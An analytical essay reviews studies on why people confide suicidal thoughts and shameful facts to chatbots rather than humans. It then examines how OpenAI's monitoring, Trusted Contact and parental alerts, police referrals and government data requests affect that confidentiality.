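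Lower trust in chatbots may also offset people's lower fear of being judged by them. *Digital Confessions* (2024) reports an experiment in which 286 people talked to a chatbot or a human, with either more or less empathy shown to them. People feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and they rated what they had disclosed as equally intimate in both cases. Of the factors studied, only how anonymous people felt directly affected the intimacy of what they disclosed. Reducing fear, as in the Ellie experiment, evidently does not guarantee that people will disclose more.

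*Self-Disclosure and AI Conversational Agents in Healthcare Contexts* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 21 quantitative studies, though its abstract reports no pooled effect sizes. It aims to identify what leads people to disclose to a health chatbot and what effects disclosure has, so it does not show whether they would have told a person less.

### Imagined consultations

In two 2026 studies, researchers asked people what they would tell a health chatbot, without having them talk to one. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026) asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation with a doctor in person, a doctor by computer or a chatbot named MindGuideBot. The conversation was the same in all three versions and ended with a question about whether the patient ever saw or heard things that others didn't.

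People were most willing to disclose to the doctor in person (4.78), followed by the doctor by computer (4.23) and then the chatbot (3.85). The gap between the doctor in person and the chatbot was substantial (*d* = 0.59), while the gap between the doctor by computer and the chatbot was smaller (*d* = 0.22) and not significant. Alsaad and colleagues conclude that people are less willing to disclose to chatbots than to humans, but their data show this only for a human in the same room.

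Even that comparison has problems. The chatbot and computer groups saw a screenshot of the chat, while the face-to-face group had only a description. Many people in the computer group also seem to have doubted that their doctor was human. They averaged 5.12 on a seven-point scale asking whether they had chatted with a machine, not far below the chatbot group's 5.92. Alsaad and colleagues attribute the reluctance to a lack of trust in AI, but they did not measure trust. When they tested how constrained people felt, they found no significant difference between the three groups.

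*LLMs for health* (Beets, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,388 Dutch adults from a panel drawn at random from the population register. Participants imagined having a condition such as anemia or an eating disorder and using a chatbot to ask questions or summarize a letter. Their willingness to share personal information such as medical data averaged 2.61 on a scale from 1 to 5. This willingness did not depend on how sensitive the condition was or whether it was physical or psychological.

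If people found chatbots especially suited to shameful topics, we might expect them to be more willing to discuss an eating disorder than anemia with one. But Beets and colleagues didn't compare chatbots with humans, and people may be much less willing to discuss an eating disorder with another person. In the scenarios, the patient had also just seen a doctor or psychologist about the condition, so the choice was whether to share it with a company's software as well.

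Willingness was higher among people who had used chatbots before, so it may rise as more people use them. It was also more strongly associated with the benefits people saw (standardized coefficient 0.46) than with the risks (−0.18). Someone who only imagines an illness feels little need for help with it, so a person kept awake by worry about a real one might disclose far more than she would have predicted in a survey.

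### A chatbot that promises to forget

A listener who forgets what you said can't repeat it later. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether people disclose more to a chatbot that promises to forget. The researchers recruited 127 people in the United States for two short chats about a day apart. The chatbot told half of them that it was a friendly stranger who would not remember the conversation, and the other half that it was a companion who would remember and get to know them. One chat was about loneliness and lost relationships, and the other was about hobbies, books and food.

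When the chat about loneliness came first, people felt more comfortable with the stranger (5.92 on a seven-point scale) than with the companion (5.20). When it came second, after a day's chat about hobbies, the difference disappeared. People who began with hobbies also enjoyed the later chat about loneliness more if the chatbot had promised to remember. Some people who talked to the companion held back details, and one avoided names or anything else that could identify people.

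The promise to forget had no clear effect on what people disclosed. On a seven-point scale, they rated their own honesty at 6.58 with the stranger and 6.45 with the companion, which left little room for improvement. On the emotional questions, they wrote 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion. That difference was not significant (*p* = 0.10), though a larger study might confirm it.

Even the effect on comfort may not be due to forgetting, because the stranger also told people that not remembering would help it stay nonjudgmental. The promise to forget was also false. Cox and colleagues logged every message to fix technical problems and count words, though they did not read the messages, so any effect of forgetting came from what people believed about the chatbot's memory.

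Comfort and closeness both increased from the first day to the second, which is a reason for caution about experiments that last a few minutes. Laban told Dolan that in his earlier work, people disclosed more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting. That may change with familiarity. *Replika in the Metaverse* describes a study by Skjuve and colleagues of 18 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, whose conversations went from superficial to emotional as their trust grew. But people who dislike confiding in a chatbot presumably stop using it, and the study had no comparison group of people getting to know a human.

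### Admitting a fact and feeling close

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes from treating two kinds of disclosure as one. A person who admits how much she drinks is giving the listener information that could embarrass or harm her, so she may hope the listener will have no opinion about it. A person who talks about her mother's death in order to feel close to someone wants the listener to understand and care. Replacing the listener with a machine could make the first kind of disclosure easier and the second less worthwhile.

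Common measures of disclosure don't separate saying more from revealing more sensitive information. A student who tells an interviewer she had three drinks, and tells a chatbot she had five, has admitted more to the chatbot in the same number of words. Another student can write a page about a holiday she loved, full of words like "I", "happy" and "friend", without revealing anything she would mind a stranger knowing.

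This difference helps reconcile the newer results with the older ones. Kleinert and colleagues asked about memories and friendship, and Warren-Smith and colleagues asked about work and personal goals. Participants in those experiments had little to hide, so talking to a machine could do little to make them more candid. Their preference for a partner they believed was human does not refute what Schuetzler and colleagues found about drinking, but we can't assume that finding carries over to language models.

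Experiments that change only the label also leave out much of what sets a chatbot apart. A chatbot answers at once, at any hour and for as long as the person likes, while a friend may be asleep or tired of the subject. Experiments like Ho's keep the partner's behavior the same to isolate the effect of belief, so they can't measure how much more someone will disclose because the chatbot is always available.

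The evidence still suggests that people disclose shameful facts more readily to a machine than to an interviewer in the room, but it comes from older, scripted programs, and an online form did about as well. People seem to share everyday worries and feelings about equally with a chatbot and a person, and may write slightly more if they think a person is reading. Knowing that the partner is an AI makes them feel somewhat less close to it. People say they would rather describe medical symptoms to a doctor in person, but they were asked only about imagined consultations.

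Suicidal thoughts don't fit neatly into any one of these kinds. A patient may be ashamed of them, want someone to care, and know that a doctor could act on them. Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems, and Zhou and colleagues pooled only studies of healthy adults, so their results are a poor guide to what such a patient would tell a chatbot.

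## Is it the lack of power that makes people talk?

A patient who hides her suicidal thoughts from her doctor but types them to a chatbot may do so because the chatbot can't have her admitted to hospital. She may also do so because it doesn't seem to judge her, because she needn't worry about distressing it, or because it doesn't know her husband or her colleagues. Its attentive replies may also build rapport, in which case she talks because of the rapport and not because the chatbot lacks power. Power does seem to matter, at least to soldiers and to some people with suicidal thoughts, but people who turn to chatbots for support more often give other reasons.

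To isolate the effect of power, researchers would have to change what a listener can do with an answer and keep everything else the same. The Ellie experiment of 2014 could not do this, because none of its listeners had any real power over the participants. The closest tests come from the armed forces, where an honest answer on a health form can affect a career.

### Three ways to question returning soldiers

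In 2013, Lucas and colleagues compared the military's official health questionnaire for returning troops with two more private ways of asking about the same symptoms. They studied 29 members of the Colorado National Guard who had just spent a year in Afghanistan. Nobody in the unit declined to take part, so the results don't come only from soldiers who were keen to talk. Technical failures reduced the sample to 24.

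The questions covered three core symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD): unwanted memories or nightmares, avoiding reminders, and being constantly on guard. Each soldier answered yes or no on the official form and let the researchers see the answers. Within two days before or after completing the form, each soldier also answered the same questions privately on a computer, identified by a number and promised confidentiality. Then a virtual human like Ellie asked about the symptoms during a longer conversation. Two coders classified the spoken answers as yes or no and agreed on every one.

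| Way of asking | Average symptoms reported (out of 3) | Yes answers from 24 soldiers (out of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Official form | 0.25 | 6 |
| Anonymous form | 0.33 | 8 |
| Virtual human | 0.79 | 19 |

If soldiers keep quiet because of the consequences, they should report many more symptoms anonymously than officially. They gave only two more yes answers on the anonymous form than on the official one, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.66). The increase from the anonymous form to the virtual human was larger (*p* = 0.04), although neither could affect anyone's career. Lucas and colleagues conclude that rapport increases reporting more than anonymity alone does.

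But 24 people are too few to rule out a large effect of anonymity. The difference between the two forms was 0.083 symptoms, and the test statistic was *F*(1, 23) = 0.19, so the standard error of the difference is about

0.083 / √0.19 ≈ 0.19.

This gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.31 to 0.48, so anonymity could have nearly tripled the average of 0.25 without a detectable effect in this sample.

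The private versions were also not strictly anonymous. The researchers could match each soldier's answers to the official form, and they filmed the conversation with the virtual human. A soldier who distrusted their promises had more reason to hold back in the filmed conversation than on the computer form, yet soldiers reported more in the conversation. This counts against power as the explanation for the virtual human's advantage, but it doesn't establish that rapport was the cause, because so much else differed between the form and the conversation.

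### Order and open-ended questions

Every soldier filled in the anonymous form before talking to the virtual human, so some may have remembered more the second time they considered the questions. Lucas and colleagues doubt that order explains the virtual human's advantage over the official form, because some soldiers filled in the official form last and it still produced the fewest reports overall. They acknowledge that this argument doesn't cover the comparison with the anonymous form, which always came first.

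The questions also differed. The official form asked whether an experience had been "so frightening, horrible, or upsetting" that the soldier had had nightmares about it in the past month. The virtual human asked, "Can you tell me about any bad dreams you've had about your experiences". A soldier who had a bad dream now and then could honestly answer no to the form and still describe the dream to the virtual human. The virtual human's question was also open-ended, so it invited soldiers to give an example instead of just ticking yes or no.

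In 2014 and 2015, the researchers tried again with 132 current and former service members, recruited through Craigslist and other channels and paid $30 each. This time the anonymous form used the same wording as the virtual human. There was no official form, because many participants had left the military or had not just returned from a deployment. The 126 people who completed both parts reported an average of 1.05 symptoms on the form and 1.21 to the virtual human (*p* = 0.08). The gap was about a third of what it had been in the Colorado unit. This suggests that wording explained part of the earlier result, although the participants were also different. The form still came first, and Lucas and colleagues list open-ended questioning as another possible explanation. They suggest testing it with an open-ended written form that makes no attempt to build rapport.

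The virtual human's advantage came entirely from people with milder symptoms. Those who scored below the median on a longer PTSD questionnaire reported 0.17 symptoms on the form and 0.53 to the virtual human (*p* < 0.001). Those above the median reported 1.95 on the form and 1.92 to the virtual human. Lucas and colleagues suggest that a virtual human could find people who hide their symptoms on ordinary questionnaires. But people with mild symptoms may have nothing to hide and may not think an occasional bad dream is worth reporting until someone asks for an example.

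Participants still on active duty reported far fewer symptoms than veterans, an average of 0.16 compared with 1.27. They had military careers to lose, so they may have doubted the promise of confidentiality no matter who was asking. But they may also have been healthier, and judging by the standard errors, there were only about 17 of them.

### Why anonymity mattered more in a larger study

Warner and colleagues studied a whole brigade about to leave Iraq and found that anonymity raised reports of mental health problems two- to fourfold. They invited 2,500 soldiers to fill in an anonymous survey in addition to the official form, and 1,712 agreed. Both contained the same questions about depression, PTSD and suicidal thoughts. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, 4.2 percent of soldiers met the criteria for depression or PTSD on the official form and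 12.1 percent on the anonymous one. For suicidal thoughts, the figures were 1.2 and 4.7 percent.

Lucas and colleagues attribute the difference between their result and that of Warner and colleagues to how each study compared answers. Lucas and colleagues compared each soldier's answers on two forms. Warner and colleagues compared the average of the 1,712 soldiers who volunteered for the anonymous survey with the average of all 3,502 who took the official assessment. If soldiers with problems were more likely to volunteer, the anonymous survey would show more symptoms even if everyone answered both forms identically.

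The published figures allow a check on how much this could matter. On the official form, 4.2 percent of 3,502 is about 147 soldiers. Suppose that every one of them volunteered for the anonymous survey. Their share of the volunteers would be

147 / 1,712 ≈ 8.6 percent,

which is still well below 12.1 percent. The same calculation for suicidal thoughts gives at most 2.5 percent, compared with the 4.7 percent who reported them anonymously. So the choice of volunteers may have exaggerated the effect of anonymity but can't account for all of it. At the very least, anonymity raised the volunteers' reports of depression or PTSD by about 40 percent and nearly doubled their reports of suicidal thoughts.

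The soldiers in Iraq may also have had more to fear. Many believed that admitting to problems would delay their return home, though Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former Army psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. The Colorado unit had already left Afghanistan. A soldier who lies on a form to get home sooner is responding to the Army's power over him, and may feel no shame about his problems.

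But soldiers also worried about what their superiors and fellow soldiers would think. Clinicians interviewed for *They'll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* likewise attributed military clients' silence to stigma and fear of the consequences. An anonymous survey protects soldiers from both, so we can't tell from Warner's result which mattered more.

### Changing the consequences, or only the name

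*The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015) comes closer to isolating the effect of power. Researchers gave 789 members of the US National Guard two questionnaires about current suicidal thoughts. The soldiers knew that their answers to one could lead to a referral to on-site military mental health staff, and that those staff would not see their answers to the other. On the questionnaire that could lead to a referral, 6.0 percent reported suicidal thoughts, compared with 9.4 percent on the other.

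The percentages imply that about 45 soldiers admitted to suicidal thoughts only on the questionnaire that couldn't lead to a referral, while about 18 did so only on the one that could. Some of the 18 may have wanted the referral. Others may have answered inconsistently, which is common when people answer two questionnaires on the same subject. The researchers also didn't vary the order of the questionnaires. Still, the same researchers collected both sets of answers, so embarrassment in front of them can't easily explain the difference. A referral does mean facing another person, who may judge the soldier but also has the power to act.

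A British study did almost the opposite, promising everyone that there would be no consequences and varying only whether people gave their names. In early 2009, Fear, Seddon and colleagues surveyed 611 British troops in Iraq for *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (2012). They alternated between two versions of a questionnaire, one that asked for no identifying details and one that asked for a name, service number and address. They told everyone that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care.

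In the anonymous group, 4.8 percent (15 people) reported symptoms of probable PTSD, compared with 1.7 percent (5 people) of those who gave their names. With so few cases, the size of the effect is very uncertain. Symptoms of common mental disorders were also more frequent in the anonymous group (22.9 percent against 18.1 percent), but that difference could be due to chance.

The troops also rated possible obstacles to seeking help. Those who answered anonymously were more likely than those who gave their names to agree that they would be seen as weak (46.6 against 34.2 percent) and that seeking help would be too embarrassing (41.6 against 32.5 percent). They were no more likely to agree that it would affect their careers (41.8 against 41.1 percent). People evidently found it harder to admit to shame under their own names, but not to career worries.

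This suggests that judgment matters even when nobody threatens consequences. But some troops may not have believed the promise, especially since the research team included military personnel.

### Confiding in a human with less power

If a listener's lack of power encourages disclosure, people should also disclose more to humans who have no power over them. *Who are the patients who deny suicidal intent?* (Bloch-Elkouby, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues, 2023) compared what 780 psychiatric outpatients in New York told their clinicians with what they told research assistants. The assistants, mostly psychology students in their early twenties, had no say in anyone's treatment.

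Of the 780 patients, 81 (10.4 percent) disclosed suicidal intent only to the research assistant and 44 (5.6 percent) only to the clinician. Just 16 told both. Having only one of them ask would have missed many of the patients who told the other.

The assistants did have a little power. They promised patients confidentiality but warned them at the start that they would inform the clinician about anyone at high risk of imminent suicidal behavior. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues suggest that patients may still have seen the assistants as remote from their treatment.

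The assistants had other advantages. They met patients up to two weeks after the clinician did, when patients had already discussed the subject once. They were under no time pressure and may have shown more empathy, while most of the clinicians were trainees. The two groups also recorded suicidal intent differently. The assistants asked whether patients had had some intention of acting on their thoughts, while the clinicians noted whether patients had indicated an intent to end their lives at some point.

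More anxious patients were especially likely to confide only in the assistant. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues think these patients may worry more about judgment or about losing their freedom, but didn't ask them why. They cite an earlier study in which Blanchard and Farber did ask patients for their reasons, and 70 percent of those who answered said they had hidden suicidal thoughts for fear of hospitalization. This is some of the most direct evidence that power matters, although it relies on patients' own accounts of why they kept quiet.

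Neither the clinicians nor the assistants belonged to the patients' families or circles of friends, so social ties can't explain the difference between them. Bloch-Elkouby and colleagues cite a large French survey by Husky and colleagues in which people tended to tell someone close to them, rather than a mental health professional, about suicidal thoughts. This fits poorly with the idea that people confide in machines mainly because machines are outside their social circle. But many people never see a professional, and the rest see their friends far more often.

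The 44 patients who told only their clinician are hard to explain if people simply disclose more to listeners without power. They confided in the person who could admit them to hospital rather than the one who couldn't. Some patients presumably speak up because the listener can act on what they say.

### What people say about choosing a chatbot

None of these studies involved a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) reports why people with mental health problems had turned to one. The researchers used software to narrow 3.3 million Reddit posts to about 2,000 that mentioned both AI and serious distress. They studied 230 posts closely to list people's reasons, experiences and wishes, then turned the list into a survey.

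The survey reached 202 US adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. All had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. In that same year, each had also had suicidal thoughts, self-harmed, received emergency or inpatient psychiatric care, or had symptoms of or treatment for a diagnosed mental health condition. About half (51.5 percent) had wished to be dead or thought about suicide. Most had professional care, with 71.3 percent in therapy, taking psychiatric medication or both.

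Participants could select several reasons for turning to AI instead of a person.

| Reason | Participants who chose it |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% |
| Worried about judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional support | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional support soon enough | 29.2% |
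| Did not think the concern was serious enough for a professional | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

The most common reason is the fear of being a burden, which has little to do with the listener's power. People with this fear worry about what their words will do to the listener, rather than what the listener will do to them. A wife might trust her husband completely and still not tell him about her suicidal thoughts, because she can imagine how much it would hurt him. At least 22 percent of participants named burden without saying that they had no one to trust, so their answers were not just about loneliness.

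When participants had to name their most important reason, 49.0 percent gave one about relationships with other people, including 17.8 percent who named burden. Another 18.8 percent named lack of access to care, and only 5.9 percent named distrust or fear of the care system. Varadarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the survey offered more reasons about relationships than about access, which probably raised the 49.0 percent figure.

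The survey may understate how much power matters. Most participants were already seeing professionals or taking prescribed medication, and people who are very afraid of professionals are less likely to do either. People who have never imagined that a chatbot might call the police are also unlikely to think of its harmlessness as a reason to use it. Participants with the most signs of risk had the weakest preference for a chatbot that offers crisis resources or transfers them to a human, which fits a fear of consequences.

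The survey also covers only why people chose a chatbot. It didn't compare what the same people told a chatbot and a human, so it can't show whether those who feared being a burden disclosed more as a result.

Some people's reasons are hard to separate. One participant who was afraid to tell a professional was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's, and nobody else could watch him if the participant were hospitalized. The participant feared a clinician's power to admit patients, but the husband would have suffered most from an admission.

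### Interviews with people who confide in software

People give much the same reasons in longer interviews. Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 users of AI companions and general-purpose chatbots, recruited through Reddit. An autistic participant who tended to overshare felt safer doing so with AI, because people would judge the oversharing. Another valued being able to talk without burdening others. A third held back less with AI than with a therapist, but also pointed out that the AI was available for hours, while therapy lasted an hour every other week. The extra time could lead to more disclosure even if the therapist had no power.

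*Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (Hofer, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against rapport as the explanation. For four weeks, 54 people, most of them young adults at a university, described their day to an app that encouraged physical activity. The app replied with one message and allowed no further conversation. In interviews with nine participants, several compared it to keeping a journal. They said they had shared more than they normally would with other people, including news of a relative's death. One participant had told the app things they "wouldn't want to bother like my friends about", and felt comfortable because it was not a person.

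Another participant liked deciding what to do with the app's advice. Friends who give advice may expect you to take it, which is a mild form of power even outside hospitals and careers. The app had almost none of the qualities that Ellie's designers tried to build in, and people still confided in it. But they felt ignored when they wrote something personal and got a generic reply, so a complete lack of rapport might eventually put them off. With nine volunteers and no human listener for comparison, these interviews can suggest explanations but can't show which one matters most.

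### What would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when a chatbot gains the ability to involve other people. An escalation feature is any function that directs the user to outside help or lets someone outside the conversation know about it. In crisis referral, the chatbot points the user to a helpline, an emergency service or a clinician without telling anyone else. In third-party notification, it tells someone outside the conversation, such as a relative or the police.

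The most useful comparison is between alerting a relative and alerting the police. A relative is the person a user is most likely to worry about burdening, and police officers can take someone to hospital by force. The prospect of an alert to a relative should reduce disclosure more than the prospect of a police alert if people keep quiet because of social ties or worry about being a burden, and less if they keep quiet because of power. The comparison is imperfect because a relative can call an ambulance and the police can call a relative.

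The predictions below apply to users who know in advance what the chatbot can do, since a feature people have never heard of can't affect what they type. Rapport is a partial exception, because it also depends on how the chatbot responds during the conversation.

| Why people confide in the chatbot | It shows a helpline | It alerts a relative | It alerts the police |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no power over them | Little change, because the user decides whether to call | Less disclosure, especially if the relative might call an ambulance | The largest drop, because the police can act against the user's will |
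| It does not judge them | Little change, unless the referral feels like a rebuke | Much less disclosure, because the relative's opinion matters to them | Less disclosure, though the officers are usually strangers |
| It cannot be burdened | Little change | Much less disclosure | Little change, unless the police contact the family |
| It has no link to their social circle | Little change | Much less disclosure | Little change, unless people they know find out |
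| They feel rapport with it | Less disclosure if the reply is abrupt or generic | Depends on whether the alert feels like care or betrayal | Less disclosure if the alert feels like betrayal |

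## Is the machine really powerless?

All three events in that table can already happen. ChatGPT shows helplines to users who talk about suicide, and its provider, OpenAI, can alert a relative or the police. (A provider is the company that runs a chatbot and can read, keep or hand over its conversations.) But when an adult confides suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's stated practice has been to leave the police out, and it alerts a relative only if the user has signed up for that. Even so, the conversation isn't secret, and users often have a poor idea of who could read it or act on it.

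### A friend run by a company

Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots in February and March 2025. Ten of them mainly used Replika. Participants regarded their chatbot as cut off from the people they knew. Friends might gossip, but one participant saw "no risk at all" of Replika telling anybody. They talked to their chatbots about their health, families and money.

Participants were warier of the companies. Chiu and Foote use Masur's distinction between horizontal privacy, which concerns other individuals, and vertical privacy, which concerns institutions. Participants felt they had more horizontal privacy with a chatbot than with a friend. To protect their vertical privacy, some withheld their full names or photos, and four used false names. One thought text was safe to share because, unlike a picture of a face, it couldn't be traced back. That is optimistic, since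 a provider may also have the user's email address or payment details. Several participants worried more that the company would lose their conversations than that it would collect too much.

Users of general-purpose chatbots seem to take fewer precautions. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who used ChatGPT, often alongside other chatbots. Almost all said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy in those conversations. A few typed instead of speaking because they found it too easy to overshare aloud.

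Almost all of these participants called the chatbot's empathy a simulation, and one said he could tell ChatGPT more because he would not feel embarrassed in front of a computer program. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data. But another participant pointed out that the law makes health professionals keep his information safe, while he had no idea who saw what he typed into a chatbot. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had found a chatbot empathic, and all 21 had used one for therapy or companionship, so other users may be more guarded.

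People in these two studies worried mostly about data leaks, training and being identified. An alert to a relative is a different kind of risk, because the company sends it on purpose. A false name doesn't protect a user who has already told the company whom to contact. The participants had little reason to raise this risk, because the last interviews took place in August 2025, nine months before OpenAI introduced such alerts for adults.

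### Who reads a flagged conversation

According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators once looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm. A distressed user who started confiding in ChatGPT then would have been right to assume that nobody was looking for people like her.

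OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes much closer monitoring. Automated tools check what users write and how they behave. When the tools flag a conversation, trained staff read it along with the surrounding messages and look for patterns over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or ban the user. A ban can cover all of the user's accounts, and OpenAI tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal a ban.

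A person who has confided only in ChatGPT loses her one confidant if OpenAI closes her account, though a ban may sound trivial next to a hospital admission. OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, for example by planning violence, not for being in despair. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, repeat that people who break the rules may lose access.

Few users can expect a person to read their messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. The software also retains more than people may suppose. OpenAI has given ChatGPT "safety summaries", which supply context in sensitive conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the summaries' accuracy at 4.34 out of 5, so some presumably contain mistakes about the user.

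### Trusted Contact, step by step

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer adults a form of third-party notification that they control themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user opts in by choosing one adult in the settings, such as a friend, relative or caregiver. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. Until then, the feature is inactive.
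2. Automated monitoring looks for talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
3. If it finds any, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages her to get in touch with the contact herself and suggests ways to begin.
4. A small team of trained people reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to finish the review within an hour.
5. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It explains that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way, asks the contact to check in and links to expert advice. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

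The user can change or remove her contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw. But the warning in the third step is not a request for permission. OpenAI doesn't say whether she can stop the message by removing her contact after the warning, while the reviewers are still reading.

Leaving out the transcript protects the details of the conversation but not the main secret. A husband who receives the message learns that his wife has been talking about self-harm, which may be what she was hiding from him. He can then call an ambulance or the police, so her conversation could still lead to a police visit even though OpenAI never contacted them.

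OpenAI developed Trusted Contact with advice from the American Psychological Association, and justifies it by citing expert guidance that social connection is one of the most important protections against suicide. But people who confide in a chatbot to avoid worrying their families, the most common reason in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, seem unlikely to sign up. For anyone who doesn't, the feature gives OpenAI no new way to reach a relative.

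### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less say. Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's have been able to receive alerts if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, though they can't read the conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to teenagers who break its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). In August, it added alerts about eating disorders.

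Researchers who tested the alerts rarely triggered one. In 2026, testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's. Playing four fictional teenagers, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although OpenAI's target is to send one within an hour.

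The testers did receive four alerts during several weeks of broader testing. Two came before OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers in August, one three hours and the other three days after the first message that signaled a crisis. Two came after the launch, both within an hour. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of the prompts on these accounts called for a crisis resource. One alert could cover many messages, but conversations about suicide continued after the four alerts and the testers received no more.

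The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI's explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. That can't explain every failure, because some of the new accounts had been linked for longer. But the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for weeks and also contained weeks of sensitive conversations, and four alerts are too few to show what triggered them.

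A parent may therefore wrongly take silence as a sign that all is well. A teenager who has confided safely for weeks may also conclude that nobody is watching, and her parents may then get an email. One of the fictional teenagers had an abusive father, and an alert could endanger a real child like her.

### When OpenAI calls the police

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI said its reviewers could refer a user to the police if the user posed an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. The company was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for users' privacy.

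That policy still appears to hold for adults. The April 2026 community safety statement reserves police referral for an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For users at risk of self-harm, it describes helplines, encouragement to seek help and the upcoming Trusted Contact feature. However, it does not repeat the August 2025 assurance, which included the word "currently" and so did not commit to keeping the policy. A suicidal user who also talks about hurting someone else can fall under the rule on violence.

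The position for minors is less settled. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told The Guardian that it might be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person seriously discusses suicide and the parents can't be reached. When ConsumerAffairs covered the remark in *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*, OpenAI had not released a written policy on which authorities it would call or what would trigger the call.

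Referrals to law enforcement are rare compared with the number of users. OpenAI made more than 200 between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, so this is roughly one referral for every five million. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not break the figure down by country, give totals for earlier quarters or say how many referrals led to an arrest. OpenAI has promised a report on its safeguards in early 2027.

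A referral can have drastic consequences for the person reported. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody. When he got out on August 13, he had to wear an electronic tag and stay away from the boy. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI cited the case as evidence that referrals disrupt violent plots. But these dates mean his custody began around June 20, so his case can't be one of the 200.

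### Tumbler Ridge

In the best-known case, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to inform the police. They banned the account but did not contact the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

In February 2026, the person behind that account carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. Police said the 18-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then died by suicide (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered the shooter's second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting banned users had missed.

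On February 26, after a meeting with Canadian ministers, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria "several months ago". Reviewers could now refer users when there might be a risk of imminent violence, even if the users had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts helped with difficult cases. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

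If the dates in the letter are right, OpenAI changed the criteria before the shooting, not in response to it, but apparently did not apply the new criteria to accounts it had already banned. After the shooting, it made further commitments, including a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds its automated systems use.

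The case matters to anyone who confides in a chatbot because the same messages that led to a ban under one version of the rules would have led to a police referral under the next, and users had no say in the change. We can't judge from this case whether the looser criteria are better overall. It draws attention to a warning that OpenAI failed to pass on, while police visits prompted by an angry fantasy or a piece of fiction are much less visible. To compare the two harms, we would need to know how many referrals are false alarms.

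### Requests from police and courts

Police can also ask for a conversation that OpenAI never flagged. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for the first half of 2026, and an OpenAI report covers the previous six months.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account data without content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
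| Content, such as conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests for content nearly doubled in half a year, perhaps because more people used ChatGPT or because more investigators thought of asking. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 83 percent of them. The requests are very few for a service of this size, but users can't know whether an old conversation will one day interest an investigator.

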